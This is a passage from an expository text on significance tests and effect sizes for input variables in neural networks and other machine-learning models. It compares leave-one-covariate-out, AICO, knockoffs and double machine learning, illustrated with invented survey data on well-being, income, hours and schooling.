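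The invented data contain both complications that are missing there. Suppose the network has learned the true function. The correlation between hours and the predictions is zero, so hours will look irrelevant, as in a linear regression. In version two, schooling has a correlation of 0.73 with the predictions, because people with more schooling have higher incomes. Schooling therefore appears to account for 54 percent of the variance in the predictions, and its p-value is practically zero. Each test involves only one input, so this is a step back from the regression table, where the other inputs are at least held fixed.

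The p-values share the weakness of Messner's, in a milder form. A network's predictions contain no noise that could hide a stray slope. In version one, a slope of 0.05 on schooling gives a correlation of only 0.02 between schooling and the predictions, but about 9,200 held-out cases are enough to make this correlation significant at the 5 percent level. This network does use schooling, so the result is correct for it, but a network trained on another sample might have a stray slope of −0.05. The effect sizes also describe the network. Income accounts for 67 percent of the variance of the predictions in version one but only 40 percent of the variance of well-being.

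## Training the network again without the variable

Cohen's f² for an input requires a second model without that input. Messner avoided training one by shuffling the input's values. Other researchers fit the network with all the inputs, delete one input's column, fit the network again, and compare the two networks' errors on test data. The increase in error is the input's leave-one-covariate-out measure, or LOCO. *Disentangled Feature Importance* describes LOCO as a rescaled version of the usual R² that does not depend on a linear equation.

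### Leaving out income, hours and schooling in turn

In version one of the invented data, a network that has learned the true function has a squared error of 4 and an R² of 0.60. The best possible network without income has an error of 8 and an R² of 0.20, so leaving out income lowers R² by 0.40. In version two, a network without income still has schooling as an input, and schooling accounts for 81 percent of the variance in income. Its error therefore rises only to 4.76, and R² falls by 0.076.

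| Loss of R² | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Version two | 0.076 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Version two, full network splits income's slope | 0.056 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Dividing these losses by 0.40, the share of variance that the full model leaves unexplained, gives Cohen's f² (1.00 and 0.19 for income).

The last row shows the main reason to retrain. Suppose the full network has learned 1 × income + 1 × schooling and has an error of 4.2. The weights, the squared slopes and ordinary shuffling all assign importance to schooling in this case, because they are computed from the full network. A network trained without schooling cannot split the effect between the two variables, so it learns 2 × income and has an error of 4.0. Because this error is lower than the full network's, schooling gets a slightly negative score.

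A loss of accuracy has no direction, so the researcher still needs an average slope or a curve to report next to it.

### A test on the other half of the data

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, turned this comparison into a significance test that works with any model. For each input, the researcher takes four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
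2. Train the model twice on the first half, once with all the inputs and once without the input in question.
3. For each person in the second half, compute the excess error, which is |outcome − prediction without the input| − |outcome − prediction with it|.
4. Divide the average excess error by its standard error and get the p-value from the normal distribution.

The test is one-sided, because only an increase in error is evidence that the input matters. A researcher who tests several inputs divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of inputs tested. Very large errors for a few people can dominate an average, so Lei and colleagues also suggest testing the median excess error with the sign test, which counts how many people have a positive excess error. The sign test is valid in samples of any size and needs almost no assumptions.

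Suppose a researcher has 1,000 cases from version two and uses 500 of them to train both networks, and each network learns the best function available to it. On the other 500, leaving out income raises the average absolute error from 1.60 to 1.74. The average excess error is 0.145 with a standard error of 0.035, so the p-value is below 0.001. In version one, the average excess error is more than nine times its standard error.

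Lei and colleagues tried the test on 200 simulated cases with 500 inputs, of which five mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, to the first half of the cases. It kept 17 inputs, including all five that mattered. On the second half, the confidence intervals for the median excess error were well above zero for those five and around zero for the other 12.

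They also compute an interval for each person's excess error. In the invented data, these intervals would show for which people hours matter. A network without hours has to use the average contribution of hours, −1, which is right for people one unit above or below average hours. It is wrong by 3 for people two units away, so their intervals would be the most likely to exclude zero.

The p-value applies only to the two fitted models. Lei and colleagues write that the inference is conditional on the model from the first half of the data. Suppose schooling has no influence, but by luck in training the network with schooling has a squared error of 4.04 on new cases and the network without it has 4.06. If the two networks' predictions typically differ by 0.14, the gap of 0.02 is about one standard error with 1,000 test cases and three and a half with 10,000. The significant result with 10,000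 cases is correct, because one of these networks predicts better than the other. But if the researcher trained both again from new random starts, the gap could easily reverse.

### The best possible predictors

Social scientists usually want to know about the population. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques*, therefore define importance without mentioning any fitted model:

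importance of an input = R² of the best possible predictor with all inputs − R² of the best possible predictor without this input

The best possible predictor predicts, for each person, the true average outcome of people with the same inputs. The definition involves only the population, so researchers using a neural network or a random forest are estimating the same number. Replacing income with its logarithm also leaves the number unchanged, because the two contain the same information.

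An obvious estimate uses the gap between the two networks' predictions:

naive importance = average of (prediction with the input − prediction without it)² ÷ variance of the outcome

This estimate is biased, and the bias shrinks too slowly as cases are added. Flexible models avoid fitting noise by smoothing, so they usually learn curves that are somewhat too flat. Suppose a network trained on version one learns a slope of 1.8 for income when the true slope is 2. The naive importance is then 1.8² ÷ 10 = 0.324 instead of 0.40.

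The missing 0.2 × income has not disappeared, however, because it is in the network's errors. Those errors therefore correlate with the gap between the two predictions, and Williamson and colleagues use this correlation to correct the estimate:

correction = average of 2 × (outcome − prediction with the input) × (prediction with the input − prediction without it) ÷ variance of the outcome

In the example, the correction is 2 × 0.2 × 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.072, which brings the estimate to 0.396. The corrected estimate equals the difference between the two networks' squared errors, divided by the variance of the outcome. It is much more accurate because squared error is lowest when the slope is right, so a slope that is off by 0.2 raises the error by only 0.2², or 0.04.

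The corrected estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples, so it has a standard error and a confidence interval. With 1,000 cases and networks that have learned the best functions, the 95 percent interval for income would be roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in version one and 0.05 to 0.10 in version two.

The theory requires the typical error of both networks to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of cases. The error of Joseph's simulated network shrank at about that rate, so it would be right at the limit. The theory also restricts how flexible the model can be if the researcher evaluates it on its own training cases. She can avoid this restriction by training on some of the cases, evaluating on the rest, and rotating until she has used every case once for evaluation.

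Williamson and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sample sizes between 100 and 10,000 cases. The outcome was a nonlinear function of two inputs, whose true importances were 0.158 and 0.342. As the samples grew, the share of corrected intervals that contained the true value rose toward 95 percent. The share fell for naive intervals, which they built by bootstrap, and these intervals soon became useless.

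In a larger simulation, Williamson and colleagues used 15 inputs, boosted trees and up to 1,000 cases, and estimated the importance of groups of five inputs. The corrected intervals again did better, but some bias remained for the group with the strongest correlations. The researchers suggest estimating the importance of whole groups when inputs are correlated.

### When the true importance is zero

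The method fails when an input does not matter, which is the case a significance test is meant to handle. In another simulation by Williamson and colleagues, the second of two inputs had no influence, but almost none of the 95 percent intervals for its importance contained zero.

If schooling adds nothing, the best predictor with schooling and the best predictor without it are the same function. The gap between the two predictions is then zero for everybody, and so is each person's term in the standard error. In a real sample, the two networks differ slightly because of luck in training, so the estimate is a small number that reflects that luck, and its confidence interval is too narrow to include zero. Collecting more cases does not help, because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. In 2017, Williamson and colleagues described a valid test for this case as an open problem.

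In 2023 the same group published a more general framework, on which *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* builds. It allows measures of accuracy besides R² and includes a test of whether a variable's importance is zero. The researcher measures the full network's accuracy on one part of the sample and the reduced network's accuracy on another. Because the two measurements come from different people, each has its own sampling error, and the standard error of the difference stays well above the random variation between training runs.

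This repair makes the test less powerful, because most of the noise in well-being cancels out of the comparison only when both networks predict the same people. With 1,000 test cases from version two, the increase in squared error from leaving out income is 6.6 times its standard error if both networks predict everybody. If each network predicts a different 500 people, the ratio is 1.9, and a test at the 5 percent level would fail to detect the increase in about four samples out of ten.

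*Introduction to vimp* (Williamson, 2025) documents an R package that computes these importances for R², classification accuracy and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to one without it. A health study, *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score*, used the AUC version with models that predict which people will gain at least 10 percent of their body weight. Leaving out age lowered the AUC by about 0.06. Leaving out a genetic risk score lowered it by 0.02, which made the score the second most important input. In a model without the genetic score, leaving out body mass index, sex or depression lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 each. These numbers are easier to explain than the Shapley values the study also reports, because each one is a loss of accuracy that a clinic would notice.

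### Adding noise to save the test

Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, designed two tests for deep networks with the same hypothesis about the population, that the best predictor is no better with the tested inputs than without them. They replace the tested inputs with a constant, such as zero, in every case rather than deleting the columns. They then train the second network on the altered data. This keeps the shape of the network the same, which is convenient when the tested inputs are a region of an image.

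Their two-split test avoids the collapse by measuring the two networks' errors on different people. The one-split test keeps the same people for both networks and adds a random number to each person's difference in error:

difference for one person = error with all inputs − error without the tested inputs + ρ × random normal number

The statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error, and a strongly negative value is evidence that the inputs matter. The random numbers average zero, so they do not bias the comparison toward either network, but they keep the standard error from shrinking to zero when the two networks are almost identical.

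If ρ is 1, the lucky gap of 0.02 in the schooling example falls from 1.1 standard errors to 0.55 with 1,000 test cases, and from 3.5 to 1.7 with 10,000. For income in version two, the same noise increases the standard error by only 4 percent, because the real differences vary much more than the noise. The increase is larger for weak effects. It would be about 60 percent if income's slope in version one were 0.2.

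With 10,000 test cases, 1.7 standard errors is still slightly beyond the one-sided 5 percent threshold, so adding noise is not enough. The test set must also be small relative to the training set, for the same reason as in Joseph's regression. One of Dai, Shen and Pan's rules for choosing the split assigns 1,312 cases to testing when there are 10,000 in total, and 1,664 when there are 100,000. This rule is very cautious, giving the one-split test false positive rates of 1 percent or less.

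Their other rule is meant to find a less wasteful split. To guarantee that the tested inputs have no influence, the researcher shuffles them, then runs the test on the shuffled data and picks the smallest training share and noise level that keep false positives at or below 5 percent. But shuffling also removes the tested inputs' correlation with the other inputs, so in a survey like version two the researcher tunes the test on easier data than the real data.

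Their main simulation used 100 mildly correlated inputs, five of them irrelevant, and a network with three layers. In this table, the hard task is to detect a group made up mostly of irrelevant inputs, and the easy task is to detect a group in which every input matters.

| Test, with the searched split | False positives, 2,000 cases | False positives, 10,000 cases | Hard group missed, 2,000 / 10,000 cases | Easy group missed, 2,000 / 10,000 cases |
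|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-split | 4.3% | 4.9% | 75% / 11% | 15% / 0% |
| Two-split | 5.0% | 4.0% | 89% / 81% | 69% / 25% |
| One-split, five random splits combined | 3.4% | 4.5% | 74% / 0% | 5% / 0% |

The one-split test is much more powerful, as we would expect from the calculation for income. Combining the p-values from several random splits increases power further and makes the result depend less on any one split or set of random numbers.

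Dai and colleagues also ran the one-split test without the added noise, in a simulation where the network received more of the inputs as the sample grew. The false positive rate was 8 percent with 2,000 cases, 11 percent with 6,000 and 19 percent with 10,000. With the noise, it stayed between 5 and 6 percent.

Tests on the weights work only if the network has no spare hidden units, but in another simulation by Dai and colleagues, networks with spare units gave fewer false positives than networks that were too small. The true function was a network with 64 units per layer. With 32 units, the false positive rate of the one-split test was 6.7 percent, and 14 percent after combining splits. With 128 units it was below 2 percent. A network that is too small cannot reach the best possible predictor, so comparing the two networks no longer estimates the importance of the input. Dai and colleagues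 think stopping the training early kept the larger network from overfitting.

### Is 0.076 the wrong answer for income?

Income has a slope of 2 in both versions, but leaving it out lowers R² only a fifth as much in version two. A method that gives 0.076 might therefore seem to understate income's effect.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure depends on the decision it will inform. They recommend the leave-one-out measure for deciding whether to collect another variable. If a survey team already asks about schooling and is considering a question about income, the new question would add 0.076 to the R². If the team wants a cheap substitute for income, the relevant measure is how well schooling alone predicts well-being (an R² of 0.324). If several questions measure the same underlying thing and the team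 wants to divide the credit among them, they recommend Shapley values.

Income's f² in the linear regression falls in the same way, but the regression table also includes the coefficient, which stays at 2. A table of leave-one-out losses has no coefficients, and a reader who takes 0.076 as the strength of income's influence will be badly misled. The 0.076 correctly measures income's unique contribution, but the table should also report a slope.

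The loss is almost useless when two inputs are near-duplicates. At a correlation of 0.99, the loss from leaving out income would be 0.008, which a survey of 1,000 people could hardly detect. The researcher can then leave out both measures of social position, and the loss is 0.40 at any correlation. This shows that social position matters, but not which measure does.

Dai and colleagues have a vivid example from 11,709 photographs of faces, which a network sorted into seven expressions. When they masked the left eye and retrained, the p-value of the one-split test was 0.16, and for the right eye it was 0.36. For both eyes together it was 0.006. They explain that each eye leaks its information to the other. A researcher who tested only single eyes would have concluded that eyes are irrelevant to facial expression. (The nose had a p-value of 0.69 and the mouth 0.001.)

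Testing inputs as a group is also useful when each has only a weak effect. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, three of five correlated inputs had small effects. Leaving these three out one at a time, as in Lei and colleagues' test, gave p-values of 0.13, 0.79 and 0.18. Testing all three together with the one-split test gave a p-value of 0.003.

Retraining the network without an input also detects influences that work only in combination with other inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example of an outcome that equals the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. A third input, Q, is a stand-in for Z and has no influence of its own. None of the three predicts the outcome alone, so testing each input by itself would find nothing. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, leaving out W removes all of the explained variance, leaving out Z removes 19 percent of it, and leaving out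 Q removes none.

### The price of retraining

Testing every input takes one training run per input plus one for the full network. Messner's German survey has 159 inputs, so this means 160 runs. Because training starts from random weights, two runs on the same data can differ by more than a weak input contributes. Averaging over ten random starts raises the total to 1,600 runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for one that takes hours to train.

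Researchers often save time by choosing settings such as the network's size or the length of training for the full set of inputs and reusing them in every run, but those settings may not suit smaller sets. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reused settings this way with boosted trees and found that models with a single input sometimes did worse than always predicting the average outcome. They attribute this to overfitting. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* uses a different shortcut, lazy training, which starts from the full network's weights and makes only a small adjustment for the missing input.

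Pretrained networks for tables, of which TabPFN is the best known, make the repeated training unnecessary. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that the network's developers trained it once, on about 10 million artificial data sets, to predict the missing outcomes in a table. A user gives it her own cases and the new cases she wants predictions for, and it returns the predictions in one pass, without changing any weights. To leave out income, she deletes the income column and runs it again. This removes one source of random differences between runs, because there are no new starting weights.

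The same idea helps with Shapley values, because TabPFN can predict without the missing columns, so nobody has to fill them in. Rundel and colleagues tested this on three data sets with six inputs each, and in nearly all cases it gave more accurate Shapley values for the same amount of computation.

The version of TabPFN they used was suitable for only about 1,000 training cases, because the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. Later versions handle more. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested TabPFN-3 in November 2026, and *TabOmics* (2026) cites a technical report on TabPFN-3.5.

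Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared TabPFN-3 and a similar network, TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalized linear regression. They simulated 200 or 1,000 cases with 10 or 50 inputs, and some inputs were stand-ins like schooling in version two. They knew the true loss from leaving out each input, so they could check the estimates.

| Rank correlation with the true leave-one-out losses | Pretrained networks | Boosted trees |
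|---|---|---|
| Curved effects | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Products of inputs only | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The pretrained networks were also closer to the true relative sizes of the losses, but they were not better at picking out which inputs had any unique contribution. They did clearly worse at this in one setting, with 1,000 cases, 50 inputs, pairs correlated at 0.9 and an outcome made up entirely of products. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TabPFN-3 scored 0.67 and TabICLv2 scored 0.57, while the trees averaged 0.75.

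A perfect model of these simulated data would have an R² of 0.80, far above the median of 0.03 that Cantrell and colleagues found in a real survey, so the rankings would be less reliable in most social research. The study measures only how close the estimates come to the truth and reports no p-values. A researcher could use TabPFN's predictions to compute Williamson and colleagues' interval or run Dai and colleagues' test, since both allow any kind of model. But both require the model's errors to shrink fast enough as cases are added, and a network whose weights never adapt to her data might not meet that condition.

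Refitting also takes computation. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that computing demands limited their study. They ran TabPFN-3 at half its default ensemble size, repeated each setting only 50 times, and left out some of the inputs in the setting with 200 cases and 50 inputs. A single survey with a few dozen inputs needs only a few dozen passes, which is manageable.

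## Masking a variable in unseen cases: the AICO test

Retraining a network for every input takes time, and two training runs can differ by chance. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, propose a test that keeps one trained network and changes only its input values. Unlike Giesecke and Horel's earlier test on squared slopes, it works with any model and needs no theory of how networks learn.

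The researcher trains the network on part of her data. For each person in the rest, the test cases, she gets two predictions. One uses the person's real inputs. For the other she masks the tested input, which means replacing its value with a fixed reference value, usually the average in the training data. She then computes

gain for one person = (outcome − prediction with the reference value)² − (outcome − prediction with the real value)²

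A positive gain means the real value brought the prediction closer to the outcome. For a yes-or-no input such as smoking, the reference value is the opposite answer.

Suppose a network has learned the true function of the invented data. For a person with income 1, hours 1.5 and noise of +1, whose well-being is 0.75, it predicts −0.25 with her real income and −2.25 with average income. The squared errors are 1 and 9, so the gain is 8. For a person with income 0.5, average hours and noise of −2, the squared errors are 4 with real income and 1 with average income, so the gain is −3. Using real income makes the prediction worse whenever the noise is larger than the change income makes to the prediction and has the opposite sign. Real income improves the prediction for 65 percent of the population, and real hours for 59 percent. Schooling doesn't affect the predictions, so its gain is always zero.

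### Counting heads

If an input does not help the network, its gain is positive for at most half of the population. The number of positive gains among the test cases then behaves like the number of heads in as many tosses of a fair coin, or of a coin that favors tails. This gives the p-value:

p-value = probability that a fair coin gives at least as many heads as there are positive gains

With 100 test cases and 65 positive gains, the p-value is 0.002. At the 5 percent level, the researcher needs at least 59 positive gains. A fair coin gives 59 or more heads 4.4 percent of the time and 58 or more 6.7 percent of the time, so no cutoff gives exactly 5 percent. Giesecke and colleagues make the test exact by calling the input significant with probability 0.26 when the count is exactly 58. They also suggest reporting the p-value as a range, which is 0.044 to 0.067 for a count of 58, since a researcher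 rarely has to make a yes-or-no decision.

This is the sign test, which Lei and colleagues also suggested for leave-one-covariate-out. It assumes only that the test cases are independent and that exact ties are rare. AICO applies it to the network as trained, so no retraining is needed. In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, Giesecke and colleagues found AICO more than a thousand times faster than leave-one-covariate-out.

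With 100 test cases, income would be significant in about 91 of 100 samples, but hours in only about 55. Hours would need about 270 test cases to reach a power of 0.9. The test loses power because it counts gains without regard to their size. In a linear regression with 100 cases, the coefficient of income is about eight times its standard error, so it would almost always be significant.

This loss of power matters more for weak inputs. If an input has a straight-line effect that accounts for 3 percent of the variance in the outcome, its real value improves the prediction in 53 percent of cases. The researcher then needs about 2,700 test cases for a power of 0.9, in addition to the training cases, whereas a linear regression needs about 280 cases in all. She can recover some of the lost power by splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part with a network trained on the other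 four. Multiplying the smallest of the five p-values by five gives a valid overall p-value.

The effect size is the median gain, and its confidence interval comes from the same coin-toss probabilities as the test. When the 100 gains are sorted from smallest to largest, the interval from the 40th to the 61st contains the population median in 96.5 percent of samples, whatever the distribution of the gains. Giesecke and colleagues also give a one-sided interval that starts at the 42nd or 43rd gain and matches the test exactly, so it lies entirely above zero when the input is significant.

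### What the median leaves out

Like leave-one-covariate-out, the test gives no direction. Its results would be the same if income lowered well-being with a slope of −2.

The median gain is also hard to compare with other effect sizes. In the invented data it is 1.25 for income and 0.08 for hours, about 16 times as large, although income contributes only twice as much variance. Most people work close to average hours, so masking barely changes their predictions. The few people with extreme hours have very large gains, but the size of those gains doesn't affect the median.

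The test can therefore miss an input that matters only to a minority. Suppose a benefit raises the well-being of one person in ten and does nothing for the others, and the network has learned this perfectly. Then at most 10 percent of the gains are positive, and the p-value is practically 1. Beck, King and Zeng conjectured that the causes of war follow a similar pattern.

The result also depends on the reference value. If the researcher masks hours with a value two units above average instead of the average, the share of cases in which the real value helps rises from 59 to 78 percent. The reference value can change how inputs rank, too. In Giesecke and colleagues' simulation, a yes-or-no input with a coefficient of 5 had the largest median gain, 25.0, ahead of a continuous input with a coefficient of 6 and a median gain of 15.8. Masking flips the yes-or-no input, which shifts every prediction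 by 5. If the reference value were the average, 0.5, the shift would be 2.5 and the median gain about 6, which would put this input in fifth place.

The researcher can also mask all the inputs and then restore the real value of only the tested one. Giesecke and colleagues offer this as a measure of what an input contributes alone, but it works badly for inputs that act in combination. Their formula contains 2 × X4 × X5, and both inputs average zero. Masking X5 therefore makes the product zero whatever the value of X4, so restoring X4 changes nothing. In their experiments, this version of the test was less likely to find such inputs and more likely to flag irrelevant ones. They recommend masking only the tested input.

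### Influence in the network and in the population

The null hypothesis of the test is that the median gain of this particular trained network is zero or less. As in Joseph's regression, an input will look irrelevant if the network has not learned its influence. Overfitting can also make a relevant input look irrelevant. If the network has learned a slope more than twice as steep as the true one, it predicts better with the input's average value than with its real values.

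Correlated inputs cause the opposite error. This table gives the share of cases in which the real value helps in version two of the invented data:

| | Income | Hours | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function, average as reference value | 65% | 59% | 0% |
| Split slope, average as reference value | 59% | 59% | 56% |
| True function, reference value predicted from the other inputs | 57% | 59% | 0% |
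| Split slope, reference value predicted from the other inputs | 60% | 59% | 47% |

If the network has divided income's slope between income and schooling, schooling will be significant in almost every sample of 1,000 test cases, which is correct for this network but wrong for the population. The last two rows use a better reference value, which Giesecke and colleagues tried as a remedy. They regress the tested input on the others and mask it with the predicted value, so a person with a high income gets the schooling typical of high incomes. Schooling then drops below 50 percent and is no longer significant.

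### Rivals that draw imitation values

Several other tests replace the real values with random imitations that respect the correlations. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the conditional randomization test. To test schooling in version two, the researcher would draw an imitation value for each person from the distribution of schooling among people with the same income, refit the model, and repeat this many times. If schooling matters, the real values should do better than nearly all the imitations. But refitting a network for every imitation takes too much computation.

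Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, avoid refitting by training the model once and comparing errors on test cases:

p-value = (1 + number of imitations with an error no larger than the real one) ÷ (1 + number of imitations)

In the example of the split slope, imitation schooling predicts as well as real schooling on average, so the test flags schooling in only 5 of 100 samples. A poor predictive model lowers the power of the test but doesn't cause false positives. The researcher also needs a good model of how schooling varies with income, because errors in that model can cause false positives.

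Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe the conditional permutation test in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*. The test shuffles the observed values instead of drawing new ones, and a person is more likely to receive a value that fits her other inputs. The test needs the same model of schooling given income. In the worst case, an error in that model causes no more false positives than it would in the conditional randomization test.

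Candès and colleagues preferred knockoffs, a faster method. The researcher adds an imitation of every input, so the model has six inputs instead of three. The imitations are correlated with each other and with the other inputs as the originals are, but they contain no further information about the outcome. She keeps an input only if the model relies on it much more than on its imitation. To make the imitations, she needs to know the joint distribution of all the inputs. Candès and colleagues point out that researchers often know more about the inputs than about the outcome, for example when other studies have recorded the same inputs for many more people. A social scientist might use a census for this.

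Knockoffs limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected, whereas a test at the 5 percent level flags each irrelevant input in at most 5 percent of samples. With a 5 percent target for knockoffs, about two of 40 selected inputs may be irrelevant. Knockoffs produce a list of inputs, without a p-value for each.

The simplest knockoffs assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution. *Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) trains a second network to generate knockoffs when the distribution is unknown.

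### Nineteen inputs and ten runs

Giesecke and colleagues compared AICO with five rivals on simulated data with 19 inputs. Twelve inputs determine the outcome, through linear terms, a square, a sine, an exponential and two products, and the other seven are irrelevant. Two of the relevant inputs have a correlation of 0.85, as do two of the irrelevant ones. In each of ten runs, they trained a network with 300 hidden units on a million cases and tested it on 500,000 more. In a second comparison, they ran the four tests 1,000 times with 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases.

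| Method, at the 5 percent level | Irrelevant inputs flagged, ten runs (70 checks) | Relevant inputs missed, ten runs (120 checks) | Irrelevant inputs flagged, 1,000 smaller runs (7,000 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICO | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | 2 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Holdout randomization test | 4 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Conditional permutation test | 5 | 0 | 6.4% |
| Deep knockoffs | 8 | 5 | not run |
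| Gaussian knockoffs | 21 | 0 | not run |

A correct test at the 5 percent level should flag about 3.5 irrelevant inputs in 70 checks, so the ten runs do not distinguish AICO from the other three tests. The 1,000 smaller runs are better evidence. In those, the holdout randomization test flagged irrelevant inputs at almost exactly the intended rate, leave-one-covariate-out at twice that rate, and AICO at a third of that rate. None of the four tests missed a relevant input.

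The invented data show why AICO flags so few. Suppose a network in version one has a stray slope of 0.05 on schooling. This pattern has no connection to the outcomes of new people, so using the real value of schooling improves the prediction in only 49.6 percent of cases. With more test cases, the test becomes less likely to flag schooling. In the tests that add noise or compare two networks, a stray pattern can favor either side.

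The Gaussian knockoffs did worst. Of the 141 inputs they selected, 15 percent were irrelevant, three times the target. For deep knockoffs the share was 6.5 percent. The Gaussian knockoffs probably exceeded the target because some of the inputs are yes-or-no answers, counts or variables with many extreme values, which a normal distribution fits poorly. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) warns that knockoffs can exceed the target when the researcher knows the distribution of the inputs only approximately.

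The simulation is easy in that the outcome contained almost no noise (the network's R² was above 0.99). Even so, AICO became less reliable when the outcome was yes or no. Over 2,000 runs, it missed three of the relevant inputs 6 to 8 percent of the time. Averaging three networks and using the better reference value reduced this to 0.2 percent or less. Power also fell quickly with fewer test cases. The test found the input in the exponential term in all ten runs with 100,000 cases, in five with 10,000 and in none with 1,000.

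The median gains in the yes-or-no version are also useless as effect sizes. For the exponential input, the median gain has sixteen zeros after the decimal point, even though its p-value is 0.00000000000002. The median is this small because the network's predicted probability for the typical case is close to 0 or 1 with or without this input.

In the newest version of the paper, rankings by SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, changed little over ten runs of the yes-or-no simulation. None of the 12 relevant inputs moved more than two places, while some moved three places in AICO's ranking and five in the leave-one-covariate-out ranking. Two ways of computing SHAP values also gave the same typical ranks. These results do not support the claim, based on these simulations in an earlier version, that SHAP rankings are highly unstable when a researcher draws new data. But each run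 had a million training cases, so a researcher with a survey of 1,000 people should still expect her ranking to change from sample to sample.

### Credit cards and mortgages

Giesecke and colleagues applied the test to 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The model combined 100 sets of boosted trees to predict who would default, and a quarter of the customers served as test cases. Nine of the 23 inputs were significant at the 1 percent level. The six strongest recorded whether the customer had paid on time in earlier months. The other three were marital status, sex and age, with much smaller gains. Education, the credit limit and the amounts billed and paid were not significant.

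For the amount paid in the latest month, the whole confidence interval lies below zero, so the model predicted most customers better with the average payment than with the real one. The amount may still be useful. A few customers make very large payments, so the average is probably well above what a typical customer pays, and a higher payment suggests a lower risk. Masking would then make most customers look safer, which improves the predictions for the majority who do not default, although a bank cares more about the minority who do.

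A second application uses a deep network that predicts the state of a mortgage in the next month, for example whether the borrower has paid it off. The training data end in 2009 and the test data run from 2010 to 2022. Because the months of one loan are not independent, Giesecke and colleagues average the error over each loan's months and treat each loan as one observation, which gives up to 46,890 observations. At the 1 percent level, 17 of 28 inputs were significant. The loan's current state had the largest median gain, 0.56, and the national mortgage rate had the second largest, 0.006.

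The p-value for the mortgage rate, which has 65 zeros after the decimal point, is still far too small. As with the stock returns, cases from the same month are not independent, and counting loans does not solve that problem.

### Why no test is valid for every population

AICO is exact because it tests a hypothesis about one network. Most researchers want to know whether income is related to well-being among people with the same schooling, which calls for a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on such tests when the variable held fixed is continuous. If a test keeps false positives at or below 5 percent in every population where conditional independence holds, it has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any real relationship, which is no better than ignoring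 the data and rejecting at random in one sample out of 20.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose we hide each person's income in the digits of her schooling in version two of the invented data, starting at the tenth decimal place. No practical test can distinguish the altered data from the original. But anyone who knows schooling to enough decimal places now also knows income, so income adds no information and the hypothesis is true. A test that detects income in the original data will also reject the hypothesis in the altered data, where rejecting it is a mistake. A test that avoids such mistakes on all data therefore cannot detect income in the original.

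The theorem does not apply if the variable held fixed has only a few categories. For example, if schooling is recorded as "degree" or "no degree", the researcher can test income within each group and combine the results. The theorem also does not apply if she knows the exact distribution of income at each level of schooling, which conditional randomization requires.

In all other cases, the researcher has to rule out some populations in advance, and the assumptions she makes depend on the test. The holdout randomization test, the conditional permutation test and knockoffs need a good approximation to the distribution of the inputs. The tests that retrain the network need errors that shrink fast enough as cases are added. AICO needs no such assumption for its p-value, but to read the result as a statement about the population, the researcher has to assume that the network learned the right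 function and that the reference value is suitable. Nobody can verify these assumptions from the data alone.

Shah and Peters recommend choosing an assumption that researchers know how to judge, and propose a test that depends on the quality of two predictions. The researcher predicts income from schooling and well-being from schooling, using any method, and tests whether the two sets of errors are correlated. Her predictions can be fairly rough, because only the product of their two average squared errors has to shrink faster than one over the number of cases. The test would detect income in version two. Like the linear regression, it would not detect hours, but she can also test hours squared.

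## One coefficient, with networks adjusting for everything else

Shah and Peters test whether two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Regressing one set on the other instead gives a slope and a standard error, as in a regression table. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) builds a general method on this idea, called double machine learning because it takes two predictions. The researcher picks one variable, such as income, and one estimand. The networks only remove the influence of the other inputs, so she doesn't have to interpret them.

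### Regressing leftovers on leftovers

The basic version of the method assumes that

well-being = θ × income + g(hours, schooling) + noise

Here θ is the coefficient the researcher wants, and g can have any shape. Economists call this a partially linear model.

An ordinary regression can be computed in a similar way. Suppose the researcher predicts well-being from hours and schooling with one linear regression and income from hours and schooling with another. She then regresses the part of well-being that hours and schooling miss on the part of income that they miss. The slope is exactly the income coefficient from the full regression. Double machine learning replaces the two linear predictions with networks:

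1. Split the 1,000 cases at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, train one network to predict well-being from hours and schooling, and another to predict income from hours and schooling.
3. For each person in the fold set aside, subtract the two predictions from the actual values. The differences are the residuals.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds.
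5. Regress the well-being residuals of all 1,000 people on their income residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

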